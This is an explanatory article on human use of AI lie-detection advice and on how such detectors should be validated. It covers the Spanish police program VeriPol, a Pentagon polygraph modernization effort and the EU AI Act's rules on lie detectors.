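Kleinberg and Verschuere collected the 1,640 statements about plans for the coming week that Ilias and colleagues later reused. They trained a classifier on four fifths of them and recruited 586 people to judge 325 of the rest. Each person judged five statements by moving a slider from "certainly truthful" to "certainly deceptive", and earned an extra £0.25 for each correct judgment.

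The slider started in the middle for one group and at the classifier's score for the other two, whose instructions explained that the score was the judgment of an artificial intelligence program. One of these two groups could move the slider anywhere, while the other could move it by at most 10 points out of 100. Participants were not told how accurate the program was or why it had given a score. The researchers averaged about three people's ratings for each statement.

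| Who decided | Lies caught | Truths believed | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% | 0.52 |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 25% | 76% | 51% | 0.49 |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% | 0.74 |
| Classifier alone | 76% | 60% | 69% | 0.75 |

People who were free to overrule the classifier did no better than those who never saw its score. They reversed 114 of its 215 correct verdicts (53%) and 51 of its 95 wrong ones (54%), so they could not tell which ones to reverse. They agreed with it 47% of the time, the same rate as people who judged alone, so its score seems to have had no useful influence on them.

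The 10-point limit preserved most of the classifier's accuracy, mainly by preventing people from changing its judgments much. It reduced the share of truthful people judged to be lying from 40% to 26%, but raised the share of lies missed from 24% to 40%. Since the area under the curve hardly changed, a stricter cutoff for judging someone to be lying would have had about the same effect without any reviewers.

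There is no sign that people who could overrule the classifier helped when it was unsure. On the 101 statements with scores between 45 and 55, the classifier was right 56% of the time and the people were right 49% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

These judges had little chance to use the kind of knowledge in the Stansted example, because they were reading about a stranger's plans and, as Kleinberg and Verschuere acknowledge, often couldn't know what would be odd for that person. An investigator who knows the suspect might do better.

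### Who asks for advice and who follows it

Von Schenk and colleagues studied what happens when people can choose whether to see a classifier's prediction. They divided 2,040 people judging the weekend plans into four groups of 510. An accusation of lying, justified or not, could cost the writer a bonus.

One group, the human judges described earlier, got no advice, and another always saw the classifier's verdict. The other two groups could request the verdict for £0.05, but in one of them the researchers withheld it and refunded the money. This let them check whether people who want advice are more inclined to make accusations even without seeing it. The judges didn't know that the classifier was about 67% accurate.

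The reported percentages work out to these counts:

| Advice | Lies caught, out of 255 | Truthful statements called lies, out of 255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 58 | 46.5% |
| Requested but withheld | 55 | 63 | 48.4% |
| Available for £0.05 | 83 | 79 | 50.8% |
| Always shown | 94 | 61 | 56.5% |
| Classifier alone | 206 | 120 | 66.9% |

Judges who were always shown the classifier's verdict caught more than twice as many lies as the group without advice, and made only three more false accusations. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the group without advice did unusually badly, but it is still the experiment's clearest evidence that advice can help. The judges still fell well short of the classifier's accuracy. They followed 87% of its "truth" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts.

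When the advice cost £0.05, 31% of judges bought it, and those who did accepted 94% of the "truth" verdicts and 85% of the "lie" verdicts. The group's overall accuracy was still close to chance because most judges hadn't bought the advice. The group also made more false accusations than when everyone saw the verdict, though that difference could be due to chance.

The people who asked to buy the program's advice don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. When the researchers withheld the advice, those who had asked for it made accusations 28% of the time and the others 21%, which isn't a reliable difference. People were more likely to ask if they thought the program detected lies better than the average person or than they did themselves, or if they thought it rarely made false accusations. How guilty they would feel about a wrong accusation made no clear difference.

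The 40% figure may therefore be an average of two very different kinds of user. Suppose that the 31% who would buy advice follow 85% of "lie" verdicts, while everyone else ignores the program and makes accusations about 20% of the time, as people do without advice. The overall accusation rate after a "lie" verdict would be:

0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20% = 40%

Von Schenk and colleagues make a similar calculation and conclude that people who wouldn't have asked for the advice disregard it. Paying for the advice might also commit people to following it, and the experiment can't rule this out. But if the calculation is right, about a third of users rarely overrule the program, and the rest decide much as they would have without it.

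### Advice before or after forming an opinion

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested whether people use advice more when they receive it early. They used material from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging over £13,000. If only one steals, that person takes everything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

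A program predicted 65.6% of contestants' choices correctly from their faces, voices and words, along with their age, sex and the size of the prize. In a first experiment with 615 participants, people watching the videos were right 53.5% of the time. The study goes beyond verbal lie detection, but it raises the same question of how people use a program's advice.

In the second experiment, people watched 20 videos and could earn a $5 bonus for an accurate prediction. Four of the videos had a flag showing that the program rated the contestant very likely to steal or very likely to split. Three of the four flags were right, but participants didn't know this. The table shows how often they were right about the flagged videos.

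| Group | People | Contestant flagged as likely to split | Contestant flagged as likely to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags shown | 204 | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Flag shown after the video | 191 | 62.6% | 46.9% |
| Flag shown before the video | 202 | 66.6% | 60.9% |

Flags shown before the video clearly helped people identify contestants who would steal, but flags shown afterwards helped little. The early-flag group was also about three points better on unflagged videos, probably by chance, so chance may also explain part of its lead on flagged videos.

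Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. Someone who has seen a flag may watch for signs that it is right, while someone who has already formed an opinion compares the flag with it. When describing how they decided, 71% of the early-flag group said they had used the flags, compared with 35% of the late-flag group. Both groups spent about the same time on each video, so the early-flag group wasn't simply saving effort.

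This makes early advice risky when the program is wrong. A detective who sees "likely to be lying" before an interview may take an innocent suspect's hesitation as confirmation. Although early flags worked better, people still relied on them less than would have been best for accuracy. They judged 64% of the flagged videos correctly, but would have judged 75% correctly if they had always followed the flags.

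### What explanations and accuracy figures do

The people who judged plans and game-show contestants got no explanation of the program's verdicts and didn't know how accurate it was. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of giving people each kind of information, using the hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and Mechanical Turk. Their classifier was 87% accurate. For each form of help, 80 people judged 20 reviews apiece and earned a small bonus for correct answers.

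| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one real and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap of the most influential words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without the verdict, the explanations improved accuracy only slightly. The heatmap highlighted ten words, shading those with more weight darker, but didn't show whether a word counted toward a real or a fake review. Accuracy improved so little because people didn't know how to interpret the words, not because the highlighting misrepresented the classifier, whose weights people can read directly. One participant noticed "my" and "I" highlighted in a fake review during the training examples, then looked for the same pattern in other reviews.

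When shown with the verdict, the heatmap raised accuracy by more than 10 points. Most of the gain came from people following the classifier more often, rather than from understanding its reasons and using them to judge its verdicts. People who saw the heatmap followed 78.7% of the verdicts. If they had chosen at random which verdicts to follow, they would have been right about 71% of the time, almost as often as the 72.5% they achieved.

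When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, people still followed 73.4% of the program's verdicts, more than when they saw the verdict alone. So an explanation can make people trust a program without telling them anything about it. This is harmless, or even useful, if the program is 87% accurate and people would otherwise be guessing, but it is dangerous when the program is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports that, in tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, explanations made people rely more on the AI's recommendations even when these were incorrect.

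Showing people accuracy figures has worked better, though they can misread these too. Lai and Tan told some participants that the classifier was only 50% accurate, which would make it useless. They still followed it more than participants who were given no figure. When the statement added that the program was "correct 5 out of 10 times", the extra trust disappeared.

Telling participants the classifier's true accuracy, 87%, seems to have done more than increase their trust. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyzes the experiment and concludes that the accuracy statement helped people tell when the classifier's judgment was better than their own, and that the heatmap helped less with this. It also notes that the classifier was so much more accurate than the participants that they had little chance to add anything.

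Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that disclosure matters most when a program performs poorly. They used transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Random guessing would identify the real person a third of the time. The AI advice came from GPT-4, which guessed correctly on about 56% of the 132 transcripts. The researchers selected sets of five transcripts on which GPT-4 was 20%, 40% or 60% accurate.

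Participants chose a contestant and could then switch to the AI's choice. When the AI was 20% accurate, people who didn't know its accuracy switched so often that they did worse than they had on their own. People who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this loss. When the AI was 60% accurate, it improved people's results by about the same amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. Participants had expected an AI to be good at this task, so learning its accuracy changed their behavior only when the accuracy was low.

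### Confident accusations

A program can also show how confident it is in each verdict. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues tested this with 373 people, who each judged ten accounts of operations, car accidents or missed deadlines from the embedded-lies collection. Half of the accounts contained lies. Participants saw an AI model's verdict on a slider, where a position closer to either end meant greater confidence, and answered on a slider of their own. The model was fictitious. The researchers set its verdicts to be 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others, and told each group the figure.

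People followed the better model more closely. On a 100-point scale, they moved its "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points toward "truth", compared with 22 points for the poor model. They changed "truth" verdicts much less, moving them toward "lie" by about 3 points for the better model and 8 for the poor one.

The researchers expected people to follow the better model more closely when it was more confident. Instead, people's judgments differed more from the model's when it was confident, especially when it classed a statement as a lie. The difference was largest among people who thought they could outperform the AI. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues suggest that a confident lie classification isn't enough by itself to overcome people's default tendency to believe others, and that people are wary of the social consequences of calling someone a liar.

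The slider alone may explain much of this. A person who ignored the model and always answered "probably truthful" would be furthest from its most confident "lie" verdicts, but wouldn't get steadily further from its "truth" verdicts as its confidence rose. People's actual departures from the model followed the same pattern, growing larger with its confidence for "lie" verdicts but not for "truth" verdicts.

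Another limitation is that the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a high-confidence verdict was no more likely to be right than a low-confidence one. The experiment therefore can't show how people would use a confidence score that indicated when the program was likely to be right. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a general study of AI advice, found almost the opposite pattern. Low and misleading confidence led participants to reject even accurate suggestions, and participants found a confident system more useful.

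By departing from the better model's judgments, participants did much worse than the model alone, with an area under the curve of 0.76 compared with its 0.90. With the poor model, participants scored 0.57, not reliably better than the model's 0.54. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, reports the 0.76 as a detection rate of 76%, but under the usual bell-curve assumption, an area of 0.76 corresponds to only about 69% accuracy on single statements.

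In these experiments, telling people how often the program is right helped more than any other form of transparency, and it helped most when the program was inaccurate. Explanations mainly made people more likely to follow the program's judgment, and confidence scores didn't help. None of the experiments tested whether an explanation helps an accused person expose a mistake, which was a main reason for wanting explanations.

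### Why people ignore some advice and follow other advice

People disregarded the classifier in one experiment and followed nearly four fifths of its verdicts in another, but they were consistently bad at choosing which verdicts to reject. The table compares how often people contradicted the classifier, based on calculations from the reported results.

| Experiment | Right verdicts rejected | Wrong verdicts rejected | Ratio | Ratio needed to beat the program |
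|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the week, free to overrule | 53% | 54% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Weekend plans, verdict always shown | 40% | 49% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Hotel reviews, verdict and heatmap | 21% | 26% | 1.3 | 6.7 |

When people can't tell a program's good advice from its bad advice, following it more often makes them more accurate if the program detects lies better than they do, and less accurate if it does worse. The same reaction to an explanation can therefore look like healthy trust in one experiment and over-reliance in another.

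How often people followed the advice depended partly on whether they had wanted it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's results suggest that advice is less persuasive when it comes after people have read the statement, yet Von Schenk's buyers received it then and followed 88% of the verdicts. Timing probably matters more for people who didn't ask for advice. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy classify the advice in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment as late because judges had read the statement first. The timing may explain why those judges ignored the advice, though they also had no accuracy figure or explanation.

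It is harder to tell how the consequences of a mistake affect people's decisions, because no experiment varied them while keeping everything else the same. In the weekend-plans experiment, an accusation could cost someone money, and people resisted verdicts that someone was lying. But participants also resisted such verdicts in the experiment by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, where they earned nothing for accuracy and the writers faced no consequences, so people can be reluctant to accuse even without a real penalty. Calling a hotel review fake may feel less like accusing a person, which would help explain why people followed more of those verdicts.

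Most participants were online volunteers reading short texts by strangers, and nobody risked an arrest or a refused insurance claim. A detective can check an alibi, ask another question and consult the case file, and so may be better at spotting a wrong verdict. Having to answer for a wrongful accusation could make a detective more cautious, or it could tempt them to blame the program. Berger and colleagues warn that people under time pressure who know that an AI usually outperforms them may accept its suggestions by default.

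### Keeping the two judgments separate

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and a program judge each case independently, so that no one has to evaluate the program's advice. If the two agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the program's verdict decides.

They simulated this arrangement with data from ten earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's hotel reviews and several on medical diagnosis. In all ten, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people advice, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Across those experiments, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the program in 71% of such cases.

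The advantage was less consistent when explanations accompanied the advice. Keeping the judgments separate was more accurate in 11 of these 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three, all involving hotel reviews. People are right about half the time on these reviews, so the second person does little better than chance. If each person's errors are unrelated to the other's and to the classifier's, two people who are 51% accurate and a classifier that is 87% accurate should reach about 70% together. That is better than the 61.9% people achieved with the bare verdict, but worse than the 72.5% they achieved with the heatmap. The arrangement also takes much more work, because the second person was needed for 49% of the reviews.

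Combining human and machine judgments would work better with people who have some skill at detecting lies. Two trained coders who are each 70% accurate, combined with a classifier that is 67% accurate, would reach 77% if their errors were unrelated. The actual gain would probably be smaller because coders and classifiers often look for the same details, so they tend to misjudge the same people, such as an honest suspect who has little to describe because he spent a quiet evening at home.

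## What a detector should be shown to do before it is used

People are bad at noticing which of a program's verdicts are wrong, so a detector needs testing before it is used, even if a person will review its verdicts. The six tests that matter follow, roughly in the order a developer would run them. The early tests take little effort and catch gross faults. The later ones need new statements from realistic settings, and a detector can fail them after passing all the early ones. All six depend on correct labels, but few datasets have labels that are certain to be correct.

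### Statements the detector has not seen

Developers should score a detector only on statements that were not used to build it. Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a method with 19 weak but real cues. With 40 to 240 participants, the usual range in this research, testing on the statements used for fitting overstated accuracy on new ones by 12 percentage points on average, and by as much as 29. If a study of 80 people tested this way and reported 75% accuracy, it should probably have reported 63% or less. Cross-validation, leaving out one statement at a time, kept the error within five points even in small samples.

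A detector should be shown to work on statements that weren't used to fit it. Computer models are nearly always tested this way, but methods that rely on human coders often aren't. Among recent studies of verbal lie detection in psychology and law that reported an accuracy, 81% fitted and tested the method on the same statements. Loconte and colleagues found this fault in only 29 of 6,136 computer models.

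A detector should also be tested on statements from people whose statements were not used to train it. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (Loconte, Russo and colleagues, 2023) did this for a dataset in which each participant gave five opinions, some honest and some not. The researchers put all five of a participant's opinions in either the training set or the test set.

### Other topics and other people

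The same study is a good model for the next test, which is whether a detector works on a kind of lie it wasn't trained on. Loconte, Russo and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a language model from Google, on opinions, memories and plans. They used three arrangements:

- **Same kind of lie:** train and test on one dataset, such as opinions. This shows whether the model can learn to detect that kind of lie at all.
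- **New kind of lie:** train on two datasets and test on the third. This shows whether what the model learned carries over.
- **Mixed lies:** train on parts of all three and test on the remaining parts. This shows whether one model can handle several kinds of lie when it has examples of each.

FLAN-T5 beat earlier results with the same kind of lie and with mixed lies, but in both cases it had been trained on examples of the kinds of lie it was tested on. A police force that applies a ready-made detector to its own interviews is using it on a "new kind of lie". Loconte and colleagues cite research in which accuracy fell to chance in that situation, and a model that could detect false opinions failed on false plans.

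The lengths of the statements in the FLAN-T5 study suggest one reason for such failures:

| Statements | Number | Average words in a truth | Average words in a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 2,500 | 67 | 51 |
| Memories | 5,506 | 270 | 241 |
| Plans | 1,640 | 47 | 54 |

A model trained on the opinions and memories could learn that truths are longer, which would cause errors on plans. The link between concrete language and truthfulness also reverses, since concrete language was more typical of truths in the plans and of lies in the opinions.

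In the meta-analysis, 24% of models were tested on independent data, and their predicted accuracy was 76.4%, which is 4.7 points lower than in cross-validation. That difference is an average over test data that closely resembled the training data and test data that differed from it more. A second batch of hotel reviews, for example, counts as independent data even if researchers collected it in the same way as the first, with the same artefacts. A buyer therefore can't reliably estimate a detector's accuracy on new material by subtracting five points from the advertised figure.

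Accuracy can fall much further even when the task hardly changes. In the first experiment of *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, a classifier correctly classified more than 80% of participants who had written about their weekend activities. In a second experiment, with new participants, accuracy was 63%.

One result did hold up in both experiments: liars mentioned more people and places than truth-tellers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that the liars over-prepared. A program built on the theory that honest accounts contain more names would have counted the extra names as a sign of honesty.

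### A frozen model and a test announced in advance

Developers who can still change the features, the type of classifier or the cutoff after seeing the test results will tend to keep whatever did well by luck. This may partly explain the drop from 80% to 63%. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance, but the machine learning in the first experiment was exploratory. Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a researcher can repeat it with different settings until the result looks good.

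Loconte and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means publishing the research questions, training procedure and evaluation method beforehand. The developer then "freezes" the trained model and runs it on newly collected statements. Kleinberg and colleagues add that researchers can save a classifier as a file and share it so others can test it on statements of their own. A police force could reasonably demand this of a vendor.

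The cutoff has to stay fixed along with the model, since moving it changes who gets accused. A prompted language model's verdicts depend heavily on its instructions, so the wording of the question and the exact version of the model have to stay fixed too. If a vendor later switches to a newer language model, the old test results no longer describe the product in use.

The test also has to be big enough to measure rare errors. Suppose a detector flags none of 100 truthful statements. Its real false accusation rate could still be about 3%, because with no errors, the usual upper limit (at 95% confidence) is 3 divided by the number of statements. At an airport with 100,000 honest passengers, a 3% rate would mean 3,000 people falsely flagged. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 truthful statements with no false flags.

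### Errors for each language, culture and group

A detector's overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 90% of honest speakers are native speakers, and that a detector wrongly flags 20% of them as lying but 50% of honest non-native speakers. Its overall error rate for honest speakers is 23%, which is close to the rate for native speakers and doesn't show that the detector is no better than a coin toss for honest non-native speakers.

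Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 82% used only English statements, so existing research gives little help with other languages. The review also cites evidence that some cues carry over between topics within a language but not between languages. A detector validated on English reviews therefore needs a new test before anyone uses it on, say, asylum interviews in Arabic. Translating the interviews into English wouldn't necessarily help, because a translator changes the word choices that the program counts.

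According to the University of Würzburg, the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer also argue that detectors often fail to escape human prejudice because developers choose the wrong variables or train them on small, unrepresentative or already biased data. The imbalance between women and men in the courtroom videos is one example.

Tests of a detector should report the share of truthful statements it wrongly flags as lies, separately for each group it will be used on. Each group needs enough people for a reliable estimate. Twenty non-native speakers, for example, are too few to tell whether a detector flags 20% or 40% of their truthful statements.

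### How common lies really are

Most test collections contain about as many lies as truths, but most real settings don't. This difference changes how likely a flagged statement is to be a lie, even if the detector works as well as it did in the test.

Take a detector that is right about 74.4% of lies and 74.4% of truths, which matches the pooled accuracy of trained classifiers, and run it on 10,000 statements. If 5% are lies, there are 500 lies and 9,500 truths. The detector catches 0.744 × 500 = 372 of the lies. It also flags 0.256 × 9,500 = 2,432 of the truths. The share of flags that are correct is:

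372 / (372 + 2,432) = 13%

The table compares this with a setting in which half of the statements are lies.

| | 5% are lies | 50% are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 372 | 3,720 |
| Lies missed | 128 | 1,280 |
| Honest people flagged | 2,432 | 1,280 |
| Flags that are correct | 13% | 74% |

Assuming one statement per person, about seven of every eight people flagged in the first setting are honest. A flag still raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 5% to 13%. That might justify another question, but hardly a refusal of entry or an arrest.

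A stricter cutoff flags fewer honest people but also catches fewer lies. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a detector of this quality that flagged only 1% of honest people would catch only about 16% of lies. Among the 10,000 statements, it would flag 78 liars and 95 honest people, so more than half of its flags would still be wrong, and it would miss 422 liars.

Developers can measure a detector's error rates on lies and truths separately, then calculate the consequences for any base rate of lying. A balanced test collection is enough for this, even if its proportions are unrealistic. The base rate is harder to establish because undetected lies don't appear in statistics. Reporting results for a range of base rates is therefore safer than choosing a convenient one.

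### Disguise and uncontrolled settings

Finally, a detector should be tested against people who are trying to beat it. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found that rewording lies can reduce the accuracy of both human judges and classifiers to chance level.

Before anyone considers using AI to detect lies in real life, Suchotzki and Gamer would require controlled laboratory experiments, large and diverse datasets without systematic bias, and validation on a large independent dataset. They don't oppose research on the subject, and they regard how accurate the technology can become as an empirical question. But they note that decades of work have found no cue, or combination of cues, that is unique to lying, and that no theory convincingly predicts one.

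Screening large numbers of people, as at an airport, differs from questioning a suspect about a specific crime. Screening tends to be unstructured and uncontrolled, and Gamer expects this to increase false alarms drastically. A passenger may give a short answer because of a missed connection, a poor grasp of the language, or a crying child. In a structured interview, everyone answers the same questions under the same conditions, so there are fewer such explanations for differences between their statements. Liars should also be rarer among passengers than among suspects, which would make a larger share of alarms false.

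Suchotzki and Gamer, citing the polygraph, warn politicians that once a method is in use, it is hard to get rid of, even as evidence accumulates that it is inaccurate and discriminates against innocent suspects. That is a strong reason to test a detector before using it.

### VeriPol

Spain's National Police eventually stopped using VeriPol, a program for spotting false reports of robbery, such as those people file to claim insurance on a phone. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues (2018), in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports*, describe how they built it with the police.

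The model is a logistic regression trained on the words and grammar of 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, so people can read its weights. "Lawyer" and "insurance" count toward a false report, while "bus" and "neck" count toward a true one. In leave-one-out cross-validation, it classified 91.5% of the reports correctly. It caught 545 of the 588 false reports and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones.

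These results are less impressive than they look, because VeriPol's accuracy measures how well it agreed with one experienced officer about relatively clear cases. The officer reviewed and labeled the reports over two years, and the researchers discarded many that were too uncertain to classify. Two other officers who judged 659 of the same reports agreed with the labels only 76% and 73% of the time. One of them judged 61% of the reports labeled true to be false, so either this officer had a severe lie bias or the labels are open to dispute.

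VeriPol may not have passed even the test on unseen statements. The researchers selected the most useful features before fitting the final model, and their settings imply a fixed list of 160. If they drew up this list once, using all the reports, every "left out" report had already influenced the choice of features. This is more likely given their results on another dataset of 1,600 hotel reviews, where the same method scored 95%. That is above the 92.5% that fine-tuned language models reached years later, and well above what logistic regression on word counts normally achieves on those reviews.

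Some of the weights would also worry a real victim. Reports of an attack from behind, or by someone in a motorcycle helmet, scored as more likely to be false, apparently because liars use these details to explain why they can't describe the robber, but real victims are robbed from behind too. Negations such as "could not see" and short reports also counted against the complainant. The words that counted toward truth included "Chinese" and one translated as "brunette/dark-skinned", so mentioning a person's ethnicity or appearance could change the score.

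It isn't clear whose language VeriPol analyzed. *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish news organization Civio, describes criticisms that researchers at the University of Valencia made in September 2024. One was that police officers write the reports, so the program analyzed the officer's version of the story. An officer who doubts a complainant may well write less. Another was that VeriPol did not account for differences in language across Spain. Eticas Foundation's *VeriPol* lists grammar among the three things the program focused on. That focus could put people with little education or poor Spanish at a disadvantage, depending on how faithfully the officer recorded their words.

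In June 2017, the police ran VeriPol for a week each in Murcia and Málaga on new robbery reports and on cases still open from that year. Officers questioned complainants whose reports had a high score, and 83.5% of them confessed to lying. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on the share of high-scoring reports that were false, because some liars may not have confessed.

The number of confessions in VeriPol's pilot is a lower bound on the number of false reports only if no honest complainant confessed. People sometimes confess falsely, as research cited in the paper shows, and the officers knew that the program had flagged the person they were questioning. The pilot also had no comparison group. The researchers compared the number of false reports uncovered with the average for June in earlier years, but during the pilot two experts in false reports visited each city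 and officers went back through months of open cases, which could also have raised the number. Questioning a random set of complainants, without telling the officers how the program had scored them, would have shown how much of the success was due to VeriPol and how many lies it missed.

The base rate of false reports also matters. Police had proved that 3.98% of Spain's robbery reports in 2015 were false, but the true share is surely higher, since more than 80% of the cases remained open. The researchers roughly estimated it at 57%. They took the figure from the police department most successful at exposing false reports and assumed that people file them equally often everywhere. The table applies VeriPol's error rates to 10,000 reports.

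| Share of reports that are false | False reports caught | Genuine victims flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 371 | 935 | 28% |
| 57% | 5,283 | 419 | 93% |

Depending on which figure is closer to the truth, a flag from VeriPol was either strong evidence or wrong nearly three times out of four. Its later use suggests that 57% was far too high, or that the police missed most of the false reports. According to Civio, the police analyzed 49,702 complaints with VeriPol in 2019 and concluded, using the program and other means, that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. If the other complaints were genuine, a program that wrongly flags 9.7% of true reports would have cast suspicion on about 4,600 victims that year.

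It is unknown how many reports VeriPol flagged. Civio asked the Interior Ministry for technical details in 2023, and after Spain's transparency council ruled in Civio's favor, the ministry supplied links to press releases. The developers had published the model's weights, but only with the words translated into English, and did not provide the original Spanish list when asked. VeriPol was thus interpretable but not very transparent, since a complainant could in principle have followed its arithmetic but had no practical way to do so.

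By 2022, use of VeriPol had fallen to 3,762 complaints. The police stopped using it on October 21, 2024, six years after its national launch. The ministry said this was because its results were not valid in court. Someone could have established that before 2018.

### The Pentagon's polygraph program

Much less is known about the American case. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for US security clearances, is modernizing its polygraph interviews. In *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, Sternstein (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, declassified slides and earlier official statements described AI tools that would analyze text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness.

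Defense News asked the agency about criticisms of these plans and published the agency's reply on October 5. The agency said that active research for the effort, called "Modernizing Polygraph", does not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of facial expressions or the voice. It said it will keep monitoring such technologies for possible later use.

In its reply, the agency ruled out much of what the slides described, but it didn't address the other AI models that scan spoken and written language for patterns of "deceptive speech". A classifier that counts words, like VeriPol, is neither a large language model nor a form of vocal analysis, so none of the agency's exclusions would rule it out.

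If the agency is still developing such a classifier, it is most likely to fail when tested at a realistic base rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applicants are hiding something serious. A detector that is 74.4% accurate on both liars and truth-tellers would flag about 7 of the 10, along with 2,557 honest applicants. Investigators would have to clear more than 300 honest people for every liar they caught, and the detector would classify the other three liars as honest. Applicants also have time to prepare, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to learn how the detector works.

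### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act allows lie detectors but regulates them. Its text, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), lists as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools" in migration, asylum and border control. A parallel entry covers law enforcement. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, training data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

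These requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for this category as December 2, 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law enforcement.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a detector from the requirements. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act does make an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. A developer might claim this exception for a detector that only gives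 advice, and in some of the experiments on advice, people did ignore the program almost completely.

The polygraph entries apply only to tools used by or for public authorities. An insurer that runs the same software on its customers' claims falls outside them, though other parts of the list may cover private uses, such as the employment entry if a company screens job applicants with a detector. The entries also don't specify whether a program that only reads text is a "similar tool". VeriPol didn't measure heart rate, but the police used it for the same purpose as a polygraph.

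The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. A developer could truthfully report 90% accuracy from cross-validation on a balanced collection of English statements. Whether that is appropriate for a border crossing depends on the detector's error rate for the travelers who cross there and on how few of them are lying.
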